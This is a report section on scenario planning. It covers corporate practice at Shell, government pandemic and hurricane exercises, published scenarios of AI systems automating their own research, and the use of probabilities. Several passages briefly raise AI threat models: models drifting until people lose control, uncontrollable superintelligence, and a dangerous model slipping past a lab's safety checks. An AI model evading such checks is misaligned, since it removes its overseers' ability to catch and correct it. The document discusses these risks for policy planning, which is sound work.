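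Scenarios need to involve senior people and address decisions those people have to make. Wilkinson and Kupers recount that in the 1980s, Shell's top managers largely ignored scenarios about global growth and shifts of power. The scenario team responded by asking executives what worried them before it started writing. One of its leaders spent six months on more than 100 interviews, each lasting three or four hours. This made the scenarios more relevant, but the approach could miss threats that executives aren't worried about.

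The organisation must then be able to act on what it has learned. Schoemaker and Phadnis argue that scenario planning seldom works alone. It needs flexible strategies, people who monitor the outside world, and managers who can change course quickly. At Shell, making it work required training and a redesign of the whole business planning system. They partly blame rigid budgets and tight performance targets, which lead managers to treat uncertainty as an enemy. The fictional lab would face this problem if it planned to move computing power from training to checks but had already promised all of it to its training teams for the year.

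Their best example of success is Alchemy, a chemical producer that used four scenarios around 2011 to test its supply chain strategy for Asia and the Pacific. The supply chain heads of 18 business units took part, and the company gave priority to projects that would work in several scenarios. By mid-2014 those projects were going ahead smoothly, while Alchemy was suspending projects that suited only one scenario.

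So a scenario exercise can still be linked to what a company does three years later, a much longer period than the workshop experiments could measure. It's less clear that Alchemy's decisions were better as a result. Projects that make sense in most futures might have survived anyway, and there was no similar company without scenarios to compare it with. Schoemaker also founded a scenario planning firm, so he has a professional interest in the method's success.

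Wilkinson and Kupers say that Shell's managing directors found scenarios unthreatening because the scenarios encouraged discussion without prescribing action. This may be why scenario planning lasted so long there, even though top managers nearly shut it down at least three times. A lab that wants its scenarios to trigger an agreed response would have to give up this advantage, and its managers would have more reason to dispute the scenarios or block the exercise.

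## Do governments act on what their crisis exercises show?

Governments usually act on only some of what their crisis exercises show. The best evidence comes from three large exercises that a real emergency of the same kind soon followed. American officials rehearsed a hurricane flooding New Orleans 13 months before Hurricane Katrina flooded the city in August 2005. The British government rehearsed an influenza pandemic in 2016, just over three years before Covid-19 arrived, and the US government did the same in 2019, about five months before. Each time, participants identified serious weaknesses, many of which remained when the emergency began.

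Official investigators later compared what governments had learned from exercises with what they had done, which researchers can rarely do for companies. But investigators mostly study disasters. If an exercise leads a government to fix a problem and nothing goes wrong, nobody holds an inquiry, so these cases probably make exercises look less useful than they are.

### Hurricane Pam and Katrina

In July 2004, more than 300 people from federal, state and local agencies and voluntary groups spent eight days in workshops about a fictional storm called Hurricane Pam. *Hurricane Pam*, a chapter of the US Senate's 2006 report on Katrina, describes a scenario in which a slow-moving hurricane floods New Orleans, kills 67,000 people and leaves at least 200,000 more needing evacuation after the storm.

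Planners normally write a plan and then test it in an exercise. Louisiana's planners had only six weeks to prepare, so they used the exercise to write the plan, and a contractor turned the workshop notes into a 120-page draft.

Part of that draft helped when Katrina struck. Under the plan, rescue crews would drop people on the nearest dry ground, and other teams would take them to temporary medical centres, where staff would decide who needed care first. During Katrina, crews brought thousands of people to dry ground, and some of the medical centres opened where the planners had intended. The federal official in charge in Louisiana also placed the contractor's staff in the operations centres to remind people what they had agreed. Eric Tolbert, who ran FEMA's response division at the time of the exercise, thought the response would have gone even worse without it. He had found the money for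 the exercise, so he wasn't neutral, but the Senate's investigators also concluded that it had improved the response.

The next step of the plan failed. Many people waited for days on dry ground without food or water because there were no vehicles to take them elsewhere. Participants had foreseen this. At a follow-up workshop in July 2005, they said that 600 buses and 1,200 drivers should be ready 50 hours before a storm hit, and that transport planning was less than 10% complete. New Orleans had reserved buses but didn't have enough qualified drivers. Under the timeline, local, state and federal agencies shared the job of arranging the buses, and none of them did it. The contractor delivered a draft transport plan two days before Katrina made landfall.

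A shortage of money caused much of the delay. Louisiana first asked FEMA to pay for planning in August 2000 and got no reply. When FEMA did find money in 2004, it considered the proposal too expensive, so state officials dropped five topics as well as pre-storm evacuation, for which they had other plans. Senator Susan Collins says in Government Executive's *Funding shortfalls cited for setbacks in storm response drill* (2006) that the original idea had been to simulate a storm that breached the levees, as Katrina did. FEMA then postponed a follow-up session planned for September 2004 because it couldn't find $15,000 for travel. By the time Katrina hit, it had committed more than $1.5 million to the project.

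The rescue plan may have worked better than the transport plan because crews could carry it out with the boats and people they already had. Getting buses required signing contracts and spending money before a storm.

### Cygnus, Alice and Covid-19

Exercise Cygnus took place over three days in October 2016 and involved more than 950 people from health bodies, 13 government departments, the devolved nations, local emergency planning groups and prisons. They acted out four meetings of the government's crisis committee, set in the seventh week of an influenza pandemic. In the scenario, the pandemic would affect up to half the population and cause between 200,000 and 400,000 excess deaths.

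The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report*, published in 2024, lists some of the exercise's 22 detailed lessons. Hospitals and care homes couldn't expand quickly enough. Hospitals planned to free beds by moving patients into social care, but social care would need a lot of help to take them. Participants relied on their memories of the mild swine flu pandemic of 2009 instead of consulting the plans. The overall conclusion was that Britain couldn't cope with a severe pandemic.

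The government did respond at first. A committee of ministers discussed pandemic influenza in February 2017, although nobody at the meeting mentioned that overall conclusion. The committee set up a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board, which planned to finish its work by early 2018. In August 2017, a senior official warned that the programme didn't have enough resources. The deadline slipped by a year. Then, from November 2018, the board didn't meet for a year while officials prepared for a possible no-deal Brexit, and the committee of ministers never met again.

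By June 2020, 14 of the 22 lessons were still incomplete. The board had finished a draft emergency law and some work on managing large numbers of deaths, but not the plans for expanding health and social care.

Brexit doesn't fully explain the delay. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry notes that the work was already behind schedule and would have missed its deadline anyway. Two former ministers argued that the Brexit preparations helped, because the government had recruited about 15,000 extra staff who could then work on the pandemic.

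The board may also have given ministers false comfort. Matt Hancock became health secretary in July 2018, four months before the board stopped meeting. He told the Inquiry that the board's existence had reassured him that everything was under control.

Exercise Alice, a smaller exercise in February 2016, had even less effect. In its scenario, an outbreak of MERS, a deadly disease caused by a coronavirus, grew from three patients to 50 confirmed cases. The exercise produced 12 actions, including writing a briefing on how South Korea had controlled MERS the year before and comparing the costs and benefits of quarantine and self-isolation. The health department never assigned the actions to anyone. It partly completed some, but it didn't write the briefing or plan for quarantine.

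An exercise about Ebola in March 2015 had a better result. Four specialist hospital centres were each confident they could treat one patient but had serious difficulties with several at once. Soon afterwards the health service started a programme to treat dangerous infectious diseases, which led to four new centres with two beds each. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry calls this a notable success for small outbreaks. But adding eight beds is a much cheaper and clearer task than reforming social care. A real Ebola epidemic was also under way at the time, so the exercise may not have been the main reason for the programme.

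### Crimson Contagion

In August 2019, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) ran a four-day exercise with 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states and 87 hospitals. In the scenario, tourists bring a new strain of bird flu out of China. The exercise began 47 days after the first American case, with forecasts of 110 million people ill and 586,000 dead.

HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) identifies several problems that soon became real. HHS was supposed to lead the response but had no power to assign tasks to other departments and no money to pay for their help. It would need more than $10 billion immediately for vaccines and other supplies. The country couldn't make enough masks, needles or drugs, and it couldn't import enough because other countries would want them too.

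HHS completed the report in January 2020, the month Covid-19 reached the United States. Officials at HHS and FEMA said they had no time to act on it, according to *Biodefense* (2021), a review by the US Congress's audit office, GAO. In March 2020 the government moved leadership of the response from HHS to FEMA, a change that some states had never rehearsed.

Lack of time is a better excuse for the United States than for Britain, since nobody could have built a mask industry in five months. But many of the problems were old. GAO examined 19 reports on earlier exercises and real outbreaks from 2009 to 2019 and found 155 weaknesses that involved more than one federal department. About two thirds concerned coordinating the response or sharing information. American agencies had held at least 74 exercises on biological threats in those years, but didn't routinely work together to look for patterns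 in the results.

A frontier lab could have even less time. HHS took about five months to produce its report. At four times the normal pace, a lab would make 20 months of progress in that time.

### Why recommendations go nowhere

To get a recommendation carried out, a government needs to give it an owner, a budget and a deadline, and have somebody outside check the result. The actions recommended after Exercise Alice had no owner. Three levels of government shared the job of providing Pam's buses, so in practice nobody did it. The Cygnus programme had an owner and a deadline but too little money, and the ministers who were supposed to check its progress had stopped meeting.

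Outsiders could do little because they often didn't know what the exercises had found. The body that represents English councils obtained the Cygnus report only in 2020, after another organisation went to court, and first heard of Alice in 2022. HHS marked its Crimson Contagion report as only for people who needed to know, and released it in September 2020 in response to a freedom of information request. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry thinks that earlier publication might have led others to demand action. This is plausible, although the warnings about New Orleans were well known and officials still didn't arrange the buses.

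Officials also have an incentive to stop once the report is written. An exercise has a visible end, and the people who ran it can say they prepared for a pandemic. Buying equipment or expanding care homes costs far more and helps only if a crisis comes, by which time the officials may have changed jobs. The Inquiry concluded that exercises and reports had become an end in themselves in Britain.

Even a recommendation assigned to a specific body can fail if that body is abolished. In 2021 GAO made 16 recommendations, including that two coordinating bodies set priorities for exercises and track the results. It later closed all 16 as "no longer valid" because a new national strategy had abolished both bodies without passing on their duties.

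The White House now leads this work, according to GAO. A lab that reorganises its safety team could similarly leave a recommendation with no one responsible for it.

### Did they rehearse the wrong threat?

Governments tend to rehearse the threat that worries them most. In 2004, three years after the September 11 attacks, only two of more than 200 American homeland security exercises were hurricane drills, according to PBS (2006). Officials from one state told GAO that before Covid-19, some localities had been reluctant to join exercises on biological threats because they thought rehearsing something that would never happen was a waste of time.

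Britain had prepared for influenza, which left gaps. No British exercise had covered a pandemic of a new disease other than influenza, so nobody had practised mass testing and contact tracing or a lockdown. Cygnus also began in the seventh week of its imagined pandemic, too late to practise stopping the virus from spreading. Alice included the question of isolating people, but only for a small outbreak. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that nobody in the health department or its public health agency had considered the two exercises together and asked how Britain might slow a new disease that could cause a pandemic. South Korea had expanded its laboratories after its real MERS outbreak, and in January 2020 it quickly found and isolated people who might be contagious.

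American exercises had gaps too. HHS had never rehearsed bringing citizens home during a pandemic, and when the first flight from Wuhan landed, its agencies were confused about who was in charge. GAO looked at 28 exercises whose reports listed the abilities they tested, and none had tested whether supply chains would hold.

But choosing the wrong disease explains only part of the failure. Hospitals and care homes need spare capacity in any severe pandemic, and a shortage of masks is just as dangerous with a coronavirus as with influenza. Alice was about a coronavirus and raised the issue of quarantine, but the health department still didn't plan for quarantine. A better scenario for Cygnus might have added another lesson to its 22 without improving preparation.

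An exercise's starting point probably matters as much as its subject. If a lab's exercise begins when AI systems already run most of its research, participants can practise controlling the process but not deciding whether to start it.

### What exercises measure

Exercises are better at revealing confusion than at predicting performance. For Crimson Contagion, HHS collected observers' notes and participants' feedback, and compared what people did with the plans. This is a good way to find out whether people know the plan, feel confident and agree about who is in charge, but it can't show whether they would save more lives in a real pandemic.

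To measure an exercise's effect, researchers would have to compare how participants and nonparticipants later handled the same emergency. Covid-19 made such a comparison possible, because 12 states had taken part in Crimson Contagion and the others hadn't. GAO interviewed officials from both groups, but only in a few states, and it didn't set out to compare their results. Even a larger comparison could be misleading, because states that join an exercise may already be better prepared.

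The records are also poor. GAO could get detailed information on only 42 of the 74 American exercises, and the reports on 14 of those didn't identify which abilities the exercises had tested.

An agency's confidence is a particularly weak measure of its preparedness. In January 2017, England's public health agency was confident that it had done everything possible about a potential shortage of laboratory capacity. Three years later, the government had to build a mass testing system from scratch.

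### Britain tries again

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommended a national pandemic exercise at least every three years. It also said governments should publish the findings within three months and, within six months, a plan that assigns each step to a body. Outsiders could then use both documents to check whether governments act on what the exercise showed.

Britain held its next big exercise, Pegasus, in September and October 2025, with thousands of participants. According to a ministerial statement on Parallel Parliament (2025), the scenario was a new enterovirus from a fictional island, and the three main days covered the disease's emergence, containment and mitigation. This corrected two faults of Cygnus, since the disease wasn't influenza and participants could try to stop it early. But an old problem had already reappeared in a warm-up exercise. The MJ's *Pandemic pandemonium* reports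 that local emergency planners there complained of inconsistent guidance and a lack of resources.

The government used early findings from Pegasus in a new strategy that replaced its 2011 influenza plan. The UK Government's *Pandemic preparedness strategy* promises the full report for winter 2026. That is more than a year after the last of the exercise's three main days, although a minister explains in Westminster Brief's *Exercise Pegasus 2025* that a final phase on recovery was due in summer 2026.

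Outside scrutiny is greater now than it was after Cygnus. The Cabinet Office's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommendations* (2025) links to a public dashboard that tracks the government's progress on the Inquiry's recommendations. People outside government are therefore more likely to notice if work stops for a year, as it did in 2018. They still can't make ministers restart it, whereas regulators who oversee nuclear plant drills and bank stress tests can demand changes.

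## Which scenarios of recursive self-improvement have been published?

Anthropic, a group of forecasters, two think tanks and the British government have all published scenarios that include recursive self-improvement. Most describe what could happen in far more detail than how to respond. Their timelines also differ. In the British government's fastest scenario, AI overtakes human experts from 2029, while the forecasters think this could well happen before 2028.

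### Anthropic's three futures

Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote *When AI builds itself*, which Anthropic published in June 2026. Clark co-founded Anthropic and heads its research institute. The paper is unusual because it comes from a frontier lab and is about that lab's own work.

In the first future, progress stalls. The judgement that makes a great researcher might not come from adding more data and computing power, or chips and electricity might run short. Anthropic includes this future "for completeness" and doesn't think it likely, because every capability it can measure has kept rising along the same curve. Even if progress stalled, people would have a lot to deal with from existing models. In its first weeks of use, one model found more than ten thousand serious software vulnerabilities, faster than people could patch them.

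In the second future, efficiency gains compound. AI does much of the development work, while people choose the direction and judge the results. A company of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. Anthropic thinks we are "likely heading into this scenario".

The third future is full recursive self-improvement. Progress depends on how much computing power the AI systems have and how quickly they find more efficient methods, while people mostly check the results. Anthropic calls this future "plausible", but is less certain than in the others whether AI would keep doing what people want. Models might discover better safety methods, or small faults might grow from one generation of models to the next until people lose control.

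Anthropic doesn't date any of the three futures, and a timeline in the same document places the last stage in "20XX?". The closest thing to a signpost for the first future is a bend in the capability curves, but Anthropic doesn't specify how large a bend would count. The bottleneck in human code review is some evidence that the second future has begun. The third has no signpost, and Anthropic warns that people might be unable to build the tools they would need to tell which path they are on. If so, a trigger would be hardest to design for the future that most needs one.

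The three futures bear mainly on whether to slow or pause frontier AI development. Anthropic wants the world to have the option of a pause, and expects that it would pause if the other leading developers verifiably did so too. Fortune (2026) overstated this position when it reported that Anthropic was urging an industry-wide pause. In Anthropic's view, a pause is credible only if it has set conditions for starting and ending and someone to judge whether they have been met, but the company doesn't propose any of these. Its own planned actions are the same whichever future arrives. It announces research and discussions with other companies and policymakers, and it also planned to talk to lawmakers, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026).

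### Clark's 60%

A month earlier, Clark (2026) had published a much more precise estimate in a personal newsletter. *Automating AI Research* gives a probability of about 60% or more that a frontier model will be able to train its own successor, with no human involved, by the end of 2028. Clark puts the probability for 2027 at 30% and considers 2026 unlikely. A smaller model might do this sooner, as a demonstration.

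The estimate rests on public tests of the skills that AI research requires. In one, AI systems have to reproduce the results of published papers using the papers' code. The best score on the hardest tasks rose from about 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025. In a harder test, systems have to improve small language models, and the best scored 25% to 28%, compared with 51% for versions made by human experts. Clark argues that AI mostly advances through the routine work of making a system bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. The estimate wasn't higher because, in May 2026, Clark didn't think AI systems had yet shown the kind of original insight that transforms a field.

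This estimate is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's wording, because few people would describe something with a 60% probability as merely "plausible". Part of the gap arises because Clark's estimate is about AI systems having a capability, whereas in the third future they routinely use it. A lab could have a model able to train its successor and still keep people in charge of the process, so Clark's event could happen within the second future.

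The futures could also follow one another. If the world is now entering the second and will reach the third by the end of 2028, the two statements are compatible. But then the second would last about two years, and a lab that planned to keep people directing its research for a decade would have misread the futures.

Clark's estimate also makes a stall seem more likely. If no model can train its successor by the end of 2028, Clark would conclude that today's methods have some fundamental deficiency and that people will have to invent something new. Anthropic explains a stall in much the same way. Clark's estimate therefore leaves a probability of up to 40% for futures with this kind of obstacle, although in some of them AI would still make labs much more productive.

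### "AI 2027" and its revisions

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) instead tells one detailed story with dates, in which a fictional company, OpenBrain, uses AI to speed up its own research. In early 2026 its algorithms improve 50% faster than they would without AI, and by January 2027 they improve three times as fast as they would without it. Over the rest of that year, its AI systems go from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing people at everything.

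AI progress as a whole speeds up by less than these figures, because they cover only better algorithms, which the story treats as about half of that progress. The other half comes from more computing power. If that half doesn't speed up, 50% faster progress in algorithms makes overall progress 25% faster.

The stated goal of AI 2027 is "predictive accuracy". The story has two endings, one in which the race continues and one in which it slows down. The team wrote the race ending first, then added the other because they also wanted to show a more hopeful outcome. Both start from roughly the same premises about technology, so a lab that tested a plan against both would not learn how the plan would fare if progress were slow. That is a weakness for planning, given that the freight experts who studied only one scenario came to favour whatever suited it. The team did think the events of 2027 could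 plausibly unfold up to five times faster or slower, taking anywhere from about ten weeks to five years. They later explained that 2027 was their single most likely year when they published, and that their median estimates were somewhat later.

Because *AI 2027* gives dates, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) could grade their own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. In February they estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, and in July they raised the estimate to about 75%. Meanwhile, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gave earlier dates than before for when a leading lab would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

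The biggest revision came in November 2026. METR, which evaluates AI models, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used these estimates to derive a speed-up factor of 1.7, which put actual progress five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, the probability of this had been below 4% even in their most aggressive model.

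They now think that in 2027 a lab will probably be able to replace all its researchers with AI and outperform the best human team working without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development much.

To its credit, the group publishes its forecasting errors. Its revisions also suggest that a lab shouldn't build its plans around a single date. In August, Kokotajlo, the group's most bullish member, gave AI a 50% chance of being able to replace a lab's researchers before 2029. By November, everyone in the group expected this in 2027. The main reason was one report from METR, and METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true rate of progress were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the old one. A lab that began a scenario project in August would have had to redo its assumptions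 before it finished.

The AI Futures Project has also used a scenario to test a policy. Its *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is a recommendation rather than a forecast, although its account of what would follow from the policy is meant as a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029, AI research becomes public, and superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) arrives only in 2040. The group argues that many policy proposals prove unworkable when someone tries to write a plausible, detailed story in which they succeed. In *Plan A*, Larsen (2026) adds that nobody has published a rival plan in nearly as much detail, and calls for competing scenarios.

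Part of this plan is already out of date under the group's own November forecast. If AI can replace a lab's researchers in 2027, an agreement in 2029 would come too late to decide how labs first use that AI. In November the group called for an industry-wide pause first and an international agreement afterwards.

### Scenarios for governments

Other sets try to cover a wider range of futures. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), written for the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, presents five scenarios, each with two endings. They range from a plateau to a rapid take-off driven by AI that improves itself. The team built them from the 512 possible combinations of answers to nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether one developer is at least a year ahead of its competitors. It discarded the combinations it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to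 policy, and grouped the rest.

One of the nine questions is whether AI can speed up the whole process of AI research and development by a factor of at least three. This is close to a signpost, because people could compare the number with measurements. Lifland and colleagues estimate that Anthropic was at a factor of 1.7 in November 2026. But the think tank doesn't specify an action to take if the factor reaches three.

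It also made the set more alarming than its own view of the future by leaving out scenarios in which powerful AI models are freely available and nobody misuses them on a large scale. It considered these scenarios plausible but thought that misuse mattered more to policymakers. The plateau scenario is already out of date, since it describes progress as having flattened by late 2026.

The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) updates a set of scenarios that British officials developed in 2023. They began with five uncertainties, each with two extreme outcomes, which gave 32 combinations. They cut these to 13, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. The new version has six uncertainties, including how capable AI becomes, how secure it is and how well countries cooperate. It leaves out any action by the British government so that departments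 can add their own policies and test them in each scenario. It does not try to estimate how likely the scenarios are.

Only one of the five scenarios, "Take-Off", has full recursive self-improvement by 2030. In two others AI speeds up its own development without fully automating it, and in a fourth it automates a large part of the work, with diminishing returns. As a test of policy, "Take-Off" may be too slow. Its leading systems outperform experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029, but several members of the AI Futures Project think this is about as likely as not to happen before 2028. Officials who treat the five scenarios as the full range of possibilities would leave out a future that informed people take seriously.

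Second, "Take-Off" combines rapid progress with the lowest scores for both security and international cooperation, so an official can't use it to find out what would happen if AI improved itself quickly but stayed under control, or whether poor security or poor cooperation does more damage.

A Canadian set of scenarios handles this better because it treats speed and control as separate questions. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, describes a workshop that the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank, held with the Canadian government in March 2025. About 30 officials, researchers and industry representatives took part. In one scenario, rival countries or companies each control a superintelligence, which creates a risk of war. In another, a single actor controls one, which creates a risk of tyranny. In the most extreme scenario, nobody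 can control the superintelligence.

The set also pairs every scenario with a policy response, though most of the responses are very general. For uncontrollable superintelligence, the response is "international cooperation to prevent" its development. However, Cass-Beggs and da Mota also recommend that scientists define capability thresholds above which developers would need permission to build a system. These thresholds would work as a trigger for action if governments agreed on them and on who gives permission.

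| Scenarios | Purpose | Range | Likelihoods | Signposts | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Inform the public and start a discussion | Stall to full recursive self-improvement | In words | None with a threshold | Research, talks and the option of a pause |
| *AI 2027* | Predict accurately | One path with two endings | 2027 the most likely year at publication | Dated milestones and speed-up factors | None recommended |
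| AI Futures Project, *AI 2040* | Recommend and test a policy | One main plan, contrasted with four others | Not a forecast of what governments will do | Dated events | US–China agreement to slow down |
| Özcan and colleagues | Help policymakers test decisions | Plateau to rapid take-off | None for individual scenarios | Nine yes-or-no questions | General policy advice |
| Government Office for Science | Stress-test British policy | Slowdown to take-off | Out of scope | Scores on six scales for 2030 | Left to departments |
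| Cass-Beggs and da Mota | Prepare for neglected security risks | Stall to uncontrollable superintelligence | Stall called unlikely | Capability levels for 2030 | A general response to each scenario |

### Do the scenarios serve their authors?

Critics suspect that scenarios like these mainly benefit the people who publish them. *RSI Is the New AGI* argues that science-fiction scenarios may be good for frightening people or raising money, but that real progress needs realistic ones. It also says Anthropic's talk of a pause "empowers doomsayers". Fortune pointed out that Anthropic, valued at almost $1 trillion, published its warning while preparing to go public. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* described the company's earlier announcements on the subject, including Clark's estimate, as partly "a positioning play" by a lab whose brand depends on being the responsible one.

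Clark told Axios that the aim had always been to "tell the whole story", including the benefits. Outsiders can't check that motive, but they can compare Anthropic's forecasts with its commercial interests. The future it expects is also the best for its business, because AI makes every employee many times more productive and people stay in charge. It considers a stall, which would hurt its investors, unlikely.

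This ranking could still be right. Cass-Beggs and da Mota, who have no AI models to sell, also think a stall is unlikely. The charge of self-interest is hard to disprove, because critics can accuse a lab of protecting its sales if it plays down the danger, or of advertising how powerful its product is if it plays up the danger.

Scenarios might also speed up a race. A story in which the first lab to automate its research gains a lasting lead gives every other lab a reason to hurry. In *AI 2027*, the fictional lab OpenBrain focuses on automating research to beat China and its American rivals. *AI 2027* states that it isn't a recommendation, but executives may still read it as one. *AI 2040*, by the same team, guesses that the heads of the leading labs already understand the danger and carry on anyway, perhaps because each sees themselves as the lesser evil. If that's right, a more frightening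 scenario could make them more determined to win the race.

It's unclear whether any published scenario has had this effect. The labs had strong reasons to automate their research anyway. When Clark wrote in May 2026, OpenAI was already aiming for an "automated AI research intern" by September, and a start-up trying to automate AI research had just raised $500 million.

The AI Futures Project also has an interest, because it wants governments to adopt its plan. Its members say they chose to test their own policy in a scenario even though this exposes them to criticism. They also planned to give prizes for the best alternatives to *AI 2027*. This openness makes mistakes easier to find, though it doesn't remove the bias. Anthropic's three futures have no dates, so it would be hard to show that they were wrong, but what happens by the end of 2028 can count for or against Clark's estimate.

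## Should a scenario carry a likelihood?

A scenario needs a likelihood when preparing for it would use up something valuable, and when informed people's odds differ enough to change the decision. In other cases a number adds little and can mislead. Scenario planners have argued for half a century about whether to include likelihoods, and publishers of scenarios about recursive self-improvement also disagree. Clark gives one event a probability of 60%, Anthropic uses words such as "plausible", and the British government gives no likelihoods in its scenarios.

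### Why Shell left out the numbers

*Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios?* (Millett, 2009) reports that Kahn thought of scenarios as hypothetical and had no use for probabilities. General Electric and Shell both learned from Kahn. General Electric's planners, led by Ian Wilson, gave probabilities to their four scenarios for the American consumer market, but Wack's team at Shell gave none. A Shell veteran remembered Wack calling probability analysis "an enemy to thinking". Wilson later adopted Shell's approach, and consultants spread it to other companies.

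Wack's followers had practical reasons for leaving out likelihoods. Managers already relied too much on forecasts, and a scenario marked "60%" looks like another forecast. Managers might plan for the likeliest scenario and forget the rest, even if an unlikely one posed the biggest threat. Teams can also usually agree on which scenarios are plausible, but rarely on how likely each one is.

A more basic objection is that probabilities have to add up to 100% across a complete list of outcomes, and in a new situation the list may leave out outcomes that nobody has imagined. Derbyshire and colleagues add that a probability is only as good as the knowledge behind it. One planner might put the risk of a flood at 5% after studying a century of records, while another puts the risk of an intelligence explosion at 5% on a hunch. The two figures look the same, but the second could easily be wrong by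 a factor of ten.

In practice, Wack was less strict. In his 1985 article, he describes one family of Shell's 1972 scenarios, in which the oil supply was disrupted, as the "most likely outcome". The team also used odds to discredit a scenario in which oil stayed plentiful, which helped managers question a comfortable belief. Shell's exploration staff gave each oil region a 30% chance of yielding the reserves this scenario required, and every region had to succeed. For three independent regions, the chance that all succeed is less than 3%. The scenario also assumed that producers would pump as much as their customers wanted, and that no war or accident would interrupt supplies. Wack named it "three miracles".

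Millett argues that managers don't treat scenarios equally even when planners ask them to. They favour the ones they find most interesting, which tend to reflect the company's culture and hopes. Having to give a probability makes managers consider likely scenarios they would rather ignore, and explain their reasons to colleagues who can object.

At the Battelle research institute, Millett used a method that builds scenarios from probabilities. Experts choose up to 24 factors, list two to four possible outcomes for each, and estimate how likely each outcome is. They also judge how much each outcome would raise or lower the chances of the others. A computer then calculates which combinations of outcomes come up most often, and these become the scenarios. Millett isn't neutral, having worked on at least 100 such projects, but even he recommends the method only for organisations with enough time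 and a culture that trusts numbers. A frontier lab has that kind of culture but may not have enough time.

Ramírez and Selin (2014), in *Plausibility and probability in scenario planning*, think the field should stop treating the two ideas as an either/or choice. After their experiment on house prices and Covid deaths, Derbyshire and colleagues asked participants what "plausible" and "probable" meant to them, and participants understood the words in much the same way. This suggests that ordinary readers don't separate them. If so, planners who call a scenario plausible are still giving readers a vague estimate of its likelihood.

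### The climate panel's unweighted scenarios

In 2000, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research for the world's governments, published a large set of scenarios for greenhouse gas emissions up to 2100 but declined to call any of them the most likely. The climate scientist Stephen Schneider objected in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (2001), arguing that people must assess how likely global warming is before they can combat it. The panel's projections at the time ran from 1.4°C to 5.8°C of warming by 2100. A government can't decide how much to spend on avoiding the top of that range without some idea of whether its probability is 1% or 30%.

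Grubler and Nakicenovic (2001), who had worked on the scenarios, replied in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* that scientists should study all the potential outcomes instead of guessing which is most likely. This makes sense for emissions, because emissions depend on what governments decide, and governments read the panel's reports. If the panel gave high emissions a probability of 5% because it expected strong climate policies, some governments might relax, making high emissions more likely.

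The panel gave no likelihoods, but climate modellers who wanted to calculate the odds of different amounts of warming still had to weight each emissions scenario. One solution was to treat 35 of them as equally likely. That is a strong assumption, because if the panel had included ten more versions of a coal-powered future, the calculated odds of severe warming would have gone up even though such a future was no more likely.

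Planners can avoid this problem by separating what people choose from what they can't control. *Probabilistic assessment of "dangerous" climate change and emissions pathways* (Schneider and Mastrandrea, 2005) estimated how probable dangerous warming would be under different emissions paths. A government can use such an estimate without forecasting its own behaviour. A frontier lab could similarly estimate how likely a dangerous model is to get past the lab's checks if AI runs most of the research and the checks stay as they are. That estimate would be more useful to the lab's managers than the probability that they will let AI run the research, because that decision is theirs.

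When a scenario has no stated likelihood, readers supply their own, as they did with the panel's next set of pathways. The highest, RCP8.5, described a world with no climate policy, where coal use grew about fivefold by the end of the century. Its designers meant it as a high-end case, but many later studies and news reports called it "business as usual", so readers mistook something close to a worst case for the expected future. In 2021 the panel still didn't generally attach likelihoods to its scenarios, but it noted that changes in the energy sector had made emissions this high unlikely. The newest round of climate modelling uses a lower top pathway.

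RCP8.5 was still useful for finding out what extreme warming would do. Shepherd, Boyd and colleagues defend a similar use of storylines, which are detailed accounts of how a climate event could unfold, with no probability attached. They think storylines guard against surprise and false precision. For example, a water company can take a past drought, make it two degrees hotter and see whether its reservoir would run dry. The company can learn that the reservoir is too small without knowing the odds of that drought, but it needs at least rough odds to decide whether a bigger reservoir is worth the money.

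### The odds of a story and the odds of an outcome

Suppose a story about automated AI research has eight steps, including AI taking over most of a lab's coding, AI taking over its experiments, the lab getting enough chips, and no government intervening. If each step has an 80% chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened, the probability of the whole story is 0.8⁸, or about 17%. A reader who finds every step likely will probably conclude, wrongly, that the whole story is likely too.

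The result is also very sensitive to the estimates for the steps. The story has a probability of 43% if each step has a 90% chance, but only 6% if each step has a 70% chance. Few people could say with confidence whether the next step in AI research has a 70% or a 90% chance, so anyone who calculates the odds of a long story this way should give a wide range.

But 17% is the probability of this particular story, not of its outcome. A lab could automate its research by other routes. If there were three such stories with no overlap, each with a probability of 17%, the outcome would have a probability of about 50%. A detailed story makes the other routes harder to imagine, so a reader can overestimate the probability of the story while underestimating that of the outcome. Planners can avoid both errors by giving odds for the outcome ("AI runs most of the lab's research by the end of 2027") and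 treating the story as one example of how it could happen.

A similar problem arises when a set of scenarios doesn't cover every possibility. Suppose a planner describes a slow, a medium and a fast future for AI research and gives them probabilities of 30%, 50% and 20%. These add up to 100%, which leaves no probability for anything else, such as a war that destroys chip factories or a treaty that stops the research. If the planner thinks there is a 25% chance of something outside the set, the three probabilities should add up to only 75%. Scaling them down proportionally gives 22.5%, 37.5% and 15%.

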